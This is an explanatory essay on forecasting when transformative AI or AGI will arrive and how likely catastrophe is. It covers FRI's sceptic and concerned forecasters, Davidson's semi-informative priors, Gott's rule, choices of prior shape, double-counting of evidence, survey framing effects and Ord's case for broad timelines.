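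Both groups expected powerful AI, as FRI defined it, to arrive this century, so late arrival does not explain the delay. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Dividing each group's forecast of existential catastrophe by its forecast of arrival gives at most about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. Almost all of the gap for this century is therefore about what happens after such AI exists. The sceptics expected that many important tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and perhaps that society would decide not to use the technology widely, which their median forecast put at 20%, against 4% for the concerned group. These reasons would postpone the danger. Some sceptics also expected AI to remain a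 tool, or to turn out well because people or other AI systems keep it under control, and those reasons bear on whether a catastrophe happens at all.

FRI's thousand-year forecasts cover both a longer period and a wider set of outcomes, and the figures for 2100 make it possible to separate the effects of these two changes. The concerned group's forecast of extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 is about 170 times the sceptics' (20% against 0.12%). For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it is less than five times as high (35% against 7.6%). Extending the period to a thousand years reduces the ratio to 1.3, so most of the fall comes from widening the set of outcomes. In percentage points, however, the wider set increases the gap by 2100 from 20 points to 27, and the longer period reduces it to 10. The claim that the groups "really" disagree about timing therefore depends on measuring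 the gap in percentage points.

The two groups also differ in which outcomes they consider likely within the wider set. For extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median forecasts were 12% for AI that kills everyone intentionally, 3% for AI that does so unintentionally and 0.5% for human misuse of AI. The sceptics gave 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%, so nearly all of their 7.6% must be population loss or misery that leaves survivors. They gave 4% to a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI, compared with the concerned group's 2%. Halving the population would be one of the worst events in history, but people could recover from it, and average well-being can fall below 4 out of 10 without anyone dying. Two people who agree on "30 or 40%" may therefore be forecasting different outcomes, such as extinction and a century of misery.

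The sceptics also thought AI was unlikely to kill most of humanity, so their doubt was not only about whether it would kill the last few survivors in remote places. Their median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, compared with 32% among the concerned participants.

The narrow definition may also understate the concerned group's estimate of the risk this century. The group's median date for AI displacing humans is 2045, which suggests that a typical member thought it at least as likely as not by then. Yet its median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 is 20%. The difference consists of futures in which people are still alive but AI has as much power over them as people have over other species. Some participants did not regard that as a bad outcome. But if the displacement is permanent and people have lost control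 of their future, it is an existential catastrophe under the definition that includes loss of control, and the group's probability of catastrophe this century could be well above 20%. For the sceptics, whose median date is 2450, the broader definition would add risk mostly in later centuries.

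## How is a prior over arrival dates built?

The forecasters in the tournament and the debates drew on everything they knew about AI. A prior for the arrival date leaves out most of that knowledge, so that people can add evidence later and count each piece only once. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built such a prior in detail in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people treat as the start of AI research. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field uses, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks how likely this person should think it, in 2021, that AGI will arrive by a given later year. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a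 human would cost.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest method comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Three sunrises don't justify certainty about a fourth, even though the sun has risen on 100% of the days observed. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance p of rising each day, and he treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. After N sunrises in N days, the chance of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise if one extra sunrise and one failure are added to the record.

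For AGI, each year counts as one trial, and every trial so far has failed. After the 64 years from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

The same rule gives implausible results for 1956. Before any trials, it assigns a 50% chance of success to the first one, so the Dartmouth researchers should have put the probability of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The result also depends on the length of a trial. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI in the first year rises from 50% to 92% (12/13).

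After enough failures, it makes little difference whether each trial lasts a month or a year. For 2021 to 2036, monthly trials give a 20.0% chance of AGI and yearly trials give 19.8%. The initial 50% distorts the estimate for longer. Davidson points out that under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived so far. But people had good reason to expect AGI to take a long time even before anyone started working on it.

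### Four inputs

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but replaces its fixed values with four inputs that the forecaster chooses. He calls the result "semi-informative" because the choices draw on common sense and comparable projects, but not on details of how AI works.

The first-trial probability, f, is the chance one would have given to success in the first trial. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.

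The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly failures bring that chance down. The name comes from the imaginary sunrise in Laplace's rule, which has v = 1. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (1/f + n/v).

Suppose f is 1/100. After 50 years of failure, the yearly chance is 1/150 with one virtual success but 1/600 with 0.1. Davidson finds the drop to 1/600 much too large, since 50 years of failure are not very surprising when success has a 1% chance each year. With ten virtual successes, a century of failure lowers the chance only to 1/110, and he finds that drop too small. He prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes and mostly uses 1. A higher number would suit someone who could compare AGI with many very similar projects. Davidson credits this connection to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed his work.

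The start of the regime is the date from which failures count. Davidson mostly uses 1956. One alternative is 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. With his central value of f, switching to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

A trial is one attempt at developing AGI, and it can be defined as a year or as a given percentage increase in research or computing power. The first-trial probability, f, has to fit that definition. If a forecaster decides on a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years and works back to f, a monthly trial gets a smaller f than a yearly one, and the predictions hardly change. This removes the problem with Laplace's rule, whose predictions depend on how finely time is divided.

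### The chance of success in the next k trials

With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(1/f + n), so the chance that it fails is (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n). To get the chance of k failures in a row, multiply k such fractions, each with n one higher than the last. Every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (1/f − 1 + n)/(1/f − 1 + n + k). The chance of at least one success is therefore

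P = k / (1/f − 1 + n + k).

With f = 1/300, 64 failures and 16 years to go, this is 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's f = 1/2 gives 16/81, or 19.8%. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, with ten years left until the end of 2036. The same two values of f give 10/379, or 2.6%, and 10/81, or 12.3%.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
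|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The formula also makes f easier to interpret. With one virtual success, f = 1/300 means a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of trying and a 50% chance within 299 years. Someone with f = 1/1000 expected a very long wait from the start, and 64 years of failure only lower their yearly chance from 1/1000 to 1/1064. A very low probability of AGI by 2036 therefore has to come mostly from a belief that AGI was always going to be extremely hard. Davidson concludes that decades of failed attempts are not enough to justify one.

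### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Since f matters more than any other input, Davidson estimates it from reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the attempt to build AGI. He gives the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but all of them succeeded, so the median understates how long such projects take. Allowing for this, he arrives at a conservative estimate of 1/300. An optimistic reading of the same class gives 1/50, and he argues that f should be above 1/3000.

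Other comparisons suggest upper limits on f. Suppose scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and one expects fewer than half a technology of that kind per decade. Then f for each should be below about 1/100, because a higher value would predict too many inventions. Davidson also assumes that history contains two developments that changed work and society as much as AGI might. After he adjusts for the faster pace of modern technology, this puts f below about 1/130, because AGI can't be more likely than a transformative development of any kind.

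The best data come from mathematics. The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved notable conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. But proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI, and Davidson considers this the least informative of his comparisons.

He settles on a range for f from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and says someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. With yearly trials, this range gives a chance of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 9%.

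The first-trial probability, f, is easy to confuse with the probability of AGI that the formula produces. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated summary, gives 4% as Davidson's best guess for f, but 4% is his probability of AGI by 2036. Using 4% as f would give about 15% for 2036, well above his range for yearly trials.

### Counting research effort instead of years

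Yearly trials treat 1960 and 2020 alike, although far more people worked on AI in 2020 and used far more computing power. Davidson therefore also tries a trial defined as a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done so far. He uses percentages because of a standard economic model of research,

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ,

where A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders further progress. If φ is less than 1, as evidence from twentieth-century research suggests, A grows as a fixed power of the total research done. Each 1% increase in total research then raises A by the same percentage. Davidson adds the assumption that every 1% increase in A is equally likely to produce AGI. This expresses his uncertainty about whether AGI needs ten times as much research or ten thousand times as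 much.

To carry over f from yearly trials, he needs to know how fast a typical field grows. He uses 4.3% a year, the average growth of the effective research workforce in the United States from 1930 to 2014. AI research seems to have grown at about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers. At that pace, one calendar year contains as many trials as two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 count as about 159 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The formula gives a probability of 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, about twice the figure for yearly trials. The faster pace also adds failures to the record, so the probability rises by less than a factor of two and a half. If a typical field instead grows at 8.6% a year, the probability falls to 5.1%.

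The third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. Davidson estimates that about five doublings of computing power have the same effect as one doubling of total research. He bases this on a study by the AI company OpenAI, which found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years.

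Between 1956 and 2020, the price of computing fell by a factor of 100 billion, and spending on the largest project rose from an assumed $1 to about $4.6 million for the language model GPT-3. Converted in the same way, these changes equal about 193 typical years of trials. Davidson expected the price to fall another hundredfold by 2036, and considered spending of either $100 million or $100 billion on the largest project by then. That adds about 36 typical years with the lower spending and 69 with the higher, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 7% or 12%, respectively.

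His central figure for computing power is even higher, 15%, because he gives half the weight to models in which the count of failures starts late. In these models, nobody could have built AGI before a project used as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks. AI projects passed that point only shortly before 2020, so there were few failures to count.

### Weighing several rules

Davidson gives each of these rules a starting weight, reserves some weight for AGI being impossible, and then uses Bayes' rule to update the weights given that AGI had not arrived by 2020. This update lowers the weight of rules that made an early arrival likely.

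Suppose someone starts with 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on the yearly rule with f = 1/300. The chance of no AGI in 64 years is 100% if AGI is impossible and 299/363, or 82%, under the yearly rule. The weight on impossibility therefore rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82), or 23%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.2%, compared with 4.2% under the yearly rule alone. If Laplace's rule replaces the yearly rule, the chance of no AGI in 64 years is only 1/65, so the weight on impossibility rises to 94% and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 1%. Once we allow that AGI may be impossible, Laplace's rule therefore gives a lower forecast than the yearly rule, even though it is much more optimistic at the start.

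Keeping the weights fixed would lead to contradictions. Davidson's example is a button that either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, each with 50% probability. Someone who never updates these weights gives every press a 25% chance of a sound, whatever has happened before. This implies a 58% chance of a sound within three presses, even though they also think there is a 50% chance that the button never makes one.

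| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on early and late start dates | all early | 85% early, 15% late | 20% early, 80% late |
| Starting weight on years, researchers and computing power | 50%, 30%, 0% | 30%, 30%, 30% | 10%, 40%, 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
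| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The central probability rises quickly at first and then slowly, partly because Davidson assumes growth in the number of researchers slows after 2036 and that spending on the largest projects stops rising. Epoch AI reads off a 10% chance by about 2044 and a median date after 2100.

These figures are a prior from 2021, as are the inputs for spending and research growth. Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for its arrival by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Even the lower figure is not a current forecast, because the calculation leaves out what AI systems have learned to do.

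### Gott's argument and the time-invariant rule

Some rules avoid choosing a first-trial probability. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a "Copernican" argument, named after the idea that people should not assume they occupy a special place. If someone comes across a process at a random moment in its life, the fraction of its total duration that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is t/(T + t), and there is a 50% chance that the remaining time is between a third of T and three times T. Gott's best-known example was the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited it in 1969. By his argument, it had a 50% chance of lasting between about 2.7 and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years after his visit.

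Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil derive the same formula starting from Laplace's rule. In their time-invariant version, success can come at any moment, at a constant but unknown rate, rather than in separate trials. If every rate is equally likely at the start, then after T years without success, the chance of success in the next t years is t/(T + t). Laplace's rule approaches this result as its trials get shorter, so the formula does not depend on choosing months or years as the trial length.

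At the end of 2026, T is 70 for AGI, so the formula gives a 10/80, or 12.5%, chance that AGI arrives in the next ten years. The median arrival date is 2096, with a 25% chance of arrival before about 2050 and a 25% chance after 2236.

These rules share Laplace's weakness at the beginning. After one year of failure, they give a 50% chance of success in the next year. Davidson compares this to guessing that a building will stand for another month because it has stood for one, even though we know most buildings last much longer. He thinks the reasoning becomes sound once something has gone on for much longer than people first expected, because its age is then better evidence than their first guess. His own formula shows how far AGI is from that point. With his central value, f = 1/300, the 299 in the denominator has the same effect as 299 extra years of failure before 1956. At the end of 2026,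 after 70 years of failure, a forecaster using that value gets the answer that Gott's rule would give after 369 years.

Another problem with Gott's argument is that people who ask when AGI will arrive are not spread evenly over the wait. If their number doubles at a steady pace until AGI arrives, about half of them will ask within the last doubling time before it does. A typical asker should then expect AGI much sooner than Gott's formula suggests. But this version also relies on an assumption about typical observers, and interest in AI could easily stop growing long before AGI exists. Because the estimate depends so heavily on which assumption is chosen, neither version should be used to set a date.

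### Is AI research a series of trials?

A model with yearly trials makes AGI more likely to arrive in the first year, 1957, than in any later year, even though nobody could have built it then. Davidson accepts that it is unrealistic to assume independent trials with a constant chance of success. One remedy is to start the trials later, which excludes the early years when AGI was out of reach but makes the chance jump suddenly at the new start date.

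A better remedy is to split AGI into parts. Suppose it needs two independent parts, and f is 1/100 for each, which keeps the chance of having both within a century at about 25%. The chance of having both by 2020 was (64/163)², or 15.4%, and the chance by 2036 is (80/179)², or 20.0%. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2020, the chance by 2036 is (20.0 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4), or 5.4%. With the same total for the century, a single part gives 4.2% and a hundred parts give 6.9%, because splitting the task moves probability from the early years to later ones. The effect is stronger in models where the steps have to come in a fixed order.

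This answer works only for someone who has no idea how many parts are finished. If three independent parts were still missing in 2020, and each had resisted 64 years of work, even Laplace's generous rule would put the probability of completing all three by 2036 at only 0.198³, or 0.8%. Davidson leaves this calculation out of his estimate because it requires a judgement about the state of AI research. It also relies heavily on the assumption of independence, under which having solved 997 of a thousand parts would not raise the probability of solving the last three.

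His most general defence is that the formula does not need the idea of trials, because it can be read as a direct statement of how much time or effort AGI might take. He expects that any other reasonable curve with the same initial difficulty, response to failure and growth in effort would change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two, though he admits that he has not proved this. This defence also answers a reader who objected, under *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong, that a "first trial" at AGI is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. A forecaster who does not want to estimate a first-trial probability can give a median waiting time instead and get the same curve.

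One academic reviewer worried about expressing this much ignorance in a single probability measure. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias would both give heads a 50% chance, although they know very different amounts. The reviewer acknowledged that giving weight to several rules partly addresses this. But averaging the rules produces a single set of probabilities again, so anyone who quotes 8% should also quote the range of 1% to 18%.

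### Can anyone choose the reference classes fairly?

Reviewers suggested that Davidson could also have compared AGI to ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and cheaply turning lead into gold. These comparisons would make AGI look much harder. He replies that most experts consider AGI possible in principle, that human beings already show general intelligence can exist, and that a well-funded field is trying to build it. The same framework would give alchemy a lower first-trial probability, a much earlier start date and far more weight on impossibility.

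This reply shows that the framework need not give absurd results, but not that 1/300 is right, because which comparisons seem relevant depends on the forecaster's own judgement about AGI. Davidson also chose his values knowing that 64 years had passed without success. If that knowledge made him pick a lower f, he has counted the failures twice.

The economist Robin Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which make their assumptions clear at the start, with papers whose readers have to dig for them. This point applies most to the estimate based on computing power, whose 15% depends on a price forecast, a spending forecast, the exchange rate between research and computation, and rough figures for what brains do. The estimate based on calendar years is cruder, but its assumptions are all easy to see.

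### What the prior leaves out

The framework does not take observed progress as an input. Two fields with the same age, growth and budget would get the same forecast even if one had solved most of its problems and the other none. Davidson left this evidence out on purpose because he wanted a starting point, and he says that people who have more direct evidence they trust should rely less on the framework. He notes that a prior of this kind would be useless for predicting the release date of a phone that its maker has already announced.

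The 8% was never Open Philanthropy's overall forecast. It left out evidence that Davidson thought, in 2021, pointed in both directions. AI systems were still far from AGI, which was a reason to lower the chance for the next few years. But expert surveys gave higher probabilities for the coming decades than his prior did, and so did his colleague Ajeya Cotra's model of how much computing power transformative AI would need. In a discussion called *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, one commenter recalls that Cotra's work implied a median wait of about 30 years and that Davidson's prior implied a much longer one.

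This prior can differ greatly from an informed forecast. The sceptics in the 2023 debate gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, compared with Davidson's 20% for AGI. The definitions differ somewhat, but most of the difference must come from evidence his framework excludes.

Anyone who adds that evidence later has to avoid double-counting what is already in the prior. The rules based on researchers and computing power already include rapid growth in both, so news that spending has risen as expected should not raise the forecast again. News about what AI systems can do can still change the forecast, because the prior does not include it.

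### Why this is not a prior for catastrophe

The same rules can't simply be applied to an AI catastrophe. Nobody has seen one since 1956, so Laplace's rule at the end of 2026 would give a 12.3% chance of one by 2036, the same as for AGI. But if a catastrophe can happen only after AGI arrives, equal probabilities mean that AGI arriving by 2036 would be certain to cause a catastrophe by then. The rule would also give 12.3% to AI bringing permanent world peace, or to anything else that has not happened yet, so the probabilities of ten mutually exclusive outcomes would add up to 123%.

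The years since 1956 don't test whether powerful AI is dangerous, because for most or all of that time no AI capable of an existential catastrophe existed. In Davidson's terms, the regime for such a catastrophe starts when AI of that kind arrives, so there are few or no failures to count, and the estimated risk depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability. Reference classes for that probability contain far fewer cases than those for research projects, since nobody can list 11 earlier cases of a species building something more capable than itself.

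The formula's shape is also wrong for catastrophe, because it makes the event practically certain in the long run. A constant hazard rate does the same, although in this formula the yearly chance keeps falling. Davidson avoids the problem for AGI by reserving 10% of the probability for AGI being impossible. A prior for catastrophe would have to reserve the full probability that no catastrophe ever happens, which could be most of the total.

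A prior over arrival dates therefore gives only the probability that AGI arrives, which must be multiplied by the probability that its arrival would lead to an existential catastrophe. Davidson's 20% probability of AGI by 2100 adds 2 percentage points to the total risk for someone who puts that second probability at 10%, and 10 points for someone who puts it at 50%.

AGI as Davidson defines it is not quite the same as transformative AI. His examples of tasks that AI could not yet do include running a company, writing a novel and being a good parent. An AI could take over without some of these abilities, such as parenting, so a dangerous system might exist before AGI in his sense. A dangerous system might also come later, if matching people at the same cost is not enough to overpower them. Davidson concedes that his judgements about the first-trial probability may not respond to small changes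 in the definition of AGI. Anyone who uses his AGI figures to estimate when transformative AI will arrive assumes that the two would arrive at about the same time.

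## Which choices tilt a prior towards urgency or towards delay?

Davidson lists his inputs, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it. Most people who name a year for transformative AI make similar choices without listing them. Some of these choices have little to do with AI, yet they can double or halve the chance that transformative AI arrives in the next few years.

### The shape of the curve

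Two people can agree that transformative AI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years and still disagree about how likely it is in the next five, because a median fixes only one point of a probability distribution. The table below compares four priors that all have a median of 20 years.

The uniform prior makes each of the next 40 years equally likely and rules out anything later. The constant-hazard prior has a hazard rate of about 3.5% a year. The heavy-tailed prior puts the chance of no arrival by year t at 20/(20 + t), which is Gott's formula for someone who has already waited 20 years. The log-uniform prior runs from one year to 400 and makes each doubling of the wait equally likely, so a wait of two to four years is as probable as one of 100 to 200.

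| Prior | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | After more than 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 40 years | 12.5% | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Constant hazard | 16% | 29% | 82% | 3% |
| Heavy-tailed | 20% | 33% | 71% | 17% |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 400 years | 27% | 38% | 65% | 23% |

The log-uniform prior gives the next five years more than twice the probability that the uniform prior does, but it also gives the highest probability of a wait of more than a century. It is the broadest of the four priors, which adds probability at both ends, so readers could cite figures from its row to argue for either urgency or delay.

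The reasonable shape for a prior depends on what the forecaster doesn't know. A constant hazard suits someone who is confident about the yearly chance of catastrophe, while the heavy-tailed form suits someone who is unsure of it. The log-uniform prior suits someone who can't say whether the wait will be years, decades or centuries. The uniform prior over 40 years is hard to defend, because anyone who holds it has to be certain of catastrophe in the fortieth year if the first 39 pass without one.

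A log-uniform prior also needs a shortest and a longest possible wait, and reducing the shortest makes early arrival more likely without any new evidence about AI. Lowering the shortest wait from a year to a month raises the chance of arrival within five years from 27% to 48%, and the median falls from 20 years to less than six. Even if the forecaster keeps the median at 20 years by stretching the longest wait to 4,800 years, the five-year chance is 37%.

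The same method can tilt a prior towards delay. A log-uniform prior from 5 to 80 years also has a median of 20 years, but it assigns zero probability to the next five years. Someone who says that transformative AI is obviously at least five years away has chosen a prior of this kind.

Most published forecasts rise to a peak after the start and then fall, but none of the four priors has this shape. A lognormal curve with this shape, a median of 20 years and about a two-thirds chance of a wait between 7 and 54 years puts only 8% of its probability on the next five years, less than any prior in the table.

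### Where the count begins

Gott's formula, t/(T + t), gives AGI a 12.5% chance of arriving in the ten years after 2026 if the count starts in 1956. The chance is about 71% if the count starts in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 5% if it starts in 1837, when Charles Babbage described a general-purpose mechanical computer.

A late start makes some sense, since failures from a time when nobody could have succeeded don't show much. But people choose 2022 because of what AI did that year, so the start date already reflects evidence of progress. This problem is worse because the formula works poorly in the first years of a count. At the end of 2023, a 2022 start would have given a probability of about 90% for the following ten years. A start in 1837 has the opposite fault, because it counts more than a century in which hardly anyone was trying.

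In Davidson's framework, the start date matters more for someone who initially thought AGI would be fairly easy to develop. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, Davidson finds that moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9% to 12% if each trial is a year, and from 15% to 25% if trials are defined by researchers' work.

### Room for "never"

All four priors in the table assume that transformative AI will arrive eventually. Suppose a forecaster accepts the heavy-tailed prior but gives a 30% chance to transformative AI never arriving. The chance of arrival within five years falls from 20% to 14%. The median moves much further, from 20 years to 50, because reaching 50% overall now takes five-sevenths of the remaining 70%. If "never" has more than half of the probability, there is no median date.

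Surveys that ask only for a year leave no room for the answer "never". The publication Cybernews included that option in an online poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 3.9% of them said AGI cannot be achieved, while 22.3% said it already exists. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. A researcher who expects AGI in five years may still think there is some chance that it never comes. The poll is also small, and the 22.3% figure suggests that many respondents had a fairly modest definition of AGI in mind.

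A large share for "never" needs reasons as well. That nobody has built transformative AI yet is a weak reason, because the same was true of every invention before someone made it. It is also easy to confuse "no catastrophe" with "no arrival". Someone who gives a 10% chance that transformative AI never arrives, and thinks 80% of possible arrivals would cause no catastrophe, should put 82% on there never being a catastrophe (10% plus 80% of the other 90%). Using that 82% as the share for "never" in a prior over arrival dates would make transformative AI look far less likely than that person believes it is.

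### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4) that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. They then see a steep trend in AI abilities, which they judge to be three times as likely if arrival is near as if it is not. Their odds rise to 3 to 4, or 43%. If they later cite the same trend as a further reason to expect AI soon, their odds rise to 9 to 4, or 69%. The second update mistakenly counts the same evidence twice, which is easy to do when the trend has already influenced the prior without being mentioned, for example through the choice of a median.

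Double-counting evidence is harder to notice when the prior is someone else's forecast. In late 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused most of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) name METR's report as the biggest single source behind their new forecasts, which predict much earlier dates. Anyone who adopts those forecasts as a prior and then updates on METR's report has counted it twice.

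Forecasts that agree may also rest on the same data. METR's best-known chart shows how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that other famous charts of a coming AI takeoff often rely on the same idea and the same data set. Three forecasts built on METR's chart are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Treating them as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the probability in the example above from 20% to 87%.

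People who expect a late arrival can also count the same evidence twice. Under Laplace's rule, 70 years without AGI lower the chance for the next year to 1/72. If a forecaster takes 1/72 as the first-trial probability and then counts the 70 years again, the chance of AGI in the next ten years falls from 12.3% to 6.6%. Similarly, several sceptics who all cite the slow spread of electricity offer only one piece of evidence between them.

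### What surveys ask

AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 2,778 researchers about timing in two ways. The fixed-probabilities version asks in how many years the chance of an event will reach a given level, such as 50%. The fixed-years version asks how likely the event is within a given number of years. Someone with a settled view of how the probability rises over time would give consistent answers to both. Few people have such a view, so the numbers in the question can suggest to them which answers are normal. Using both versions at least keeps one set of numbers from deciding the result.

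The choice of milestone has a much larger effect. AI Impacts asks researchers when they expect "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the second milestone should come no later than the first. Yet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers in the latest survey put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2042, but on full automation of every occupation only by 2098.

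The gap was even wider in the 2023 survey. According to the survey paper, the difference would seem to be a framing effect if both questions describe the same event. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests instead that researchers may expect people to bar AI from at least one job. That would explain the late date for occupations, although the question is about what machines could do, not what people would allow. Nobody has asked the follow-up questions needed to decide between the two explanations.

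Until someone does, a reader can shift the forecast by 56 years by choosing which answer to quote. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the earlier answer is reported most often. It reanalyses the 2023 data by combining both milestones, fitting a more flexible curve to each person's answers, and using the median of people's probabilities instead of the mean used in the original analysis.

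| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, new method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The result that most people see puts the chance of HLMI by 2031 at 20%. The combined analysis, which uses answers from the same researchers, doesn't reach 20% until 2048.

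Two surveys can also use the same label for different events. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in the project's 2025 survey gave a median of 2030 for "HLMI". That survey defined the term as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, while AI Impacts' definition also includes physical work.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. After criticism from readers, Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* restored the wording of the question. The same answer can reflect very different probabilities of rapid progress. An expert who is sure that progress will be slow, but expects 23%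 of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23%. So would an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects everyone to recognise it if it happens.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability widely instead of choosing between early and late dates. His main reason is that well-informed people disagree. A narrow forecast implies that people whose estimates fall outside its range have almost no chance of being the better judge, but when equals disagree, Ord says, the other person is right about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence.

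Ord's other reason is that forecasters known for one date often have broad distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project led the work on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a very fast takeoff. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, which Ord considers a better summary than "four years".

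Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that such AI arrives within five years.

Ord's forecast is broader than a constant hazard with the same median, mostly at the late end. He gives 10% to the next three years, compared with 16% under the constant hazard, and 10% to a wait of more than a century, compared with less than 1%. A broad prior can therefore imply less urgency about the next few years than a simple one with the same median.

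The record of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland also supports Ord. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* reports that Lifland's median year for the arrival of AI that dominates top experts was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 that July and 2035 in November. A year later, he and his co-authors gave such AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. It is reasonable to change a forecast when important evidence arrives, but if a year and a half of evidence can move a median several years in each direction, the uncertainty was much wider than any single year suggested.

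### Does deference to other experts change much?

Some people who expect AI research to be fully automated within about five years say that deferring to other experts changes their forecast little. They have already talked to many people who disagree and taken their arguments into account. Deferring also pulls them towards forecasters who expect automation even sooner. Overall, it makes their distribution a little wider and its median a little later.

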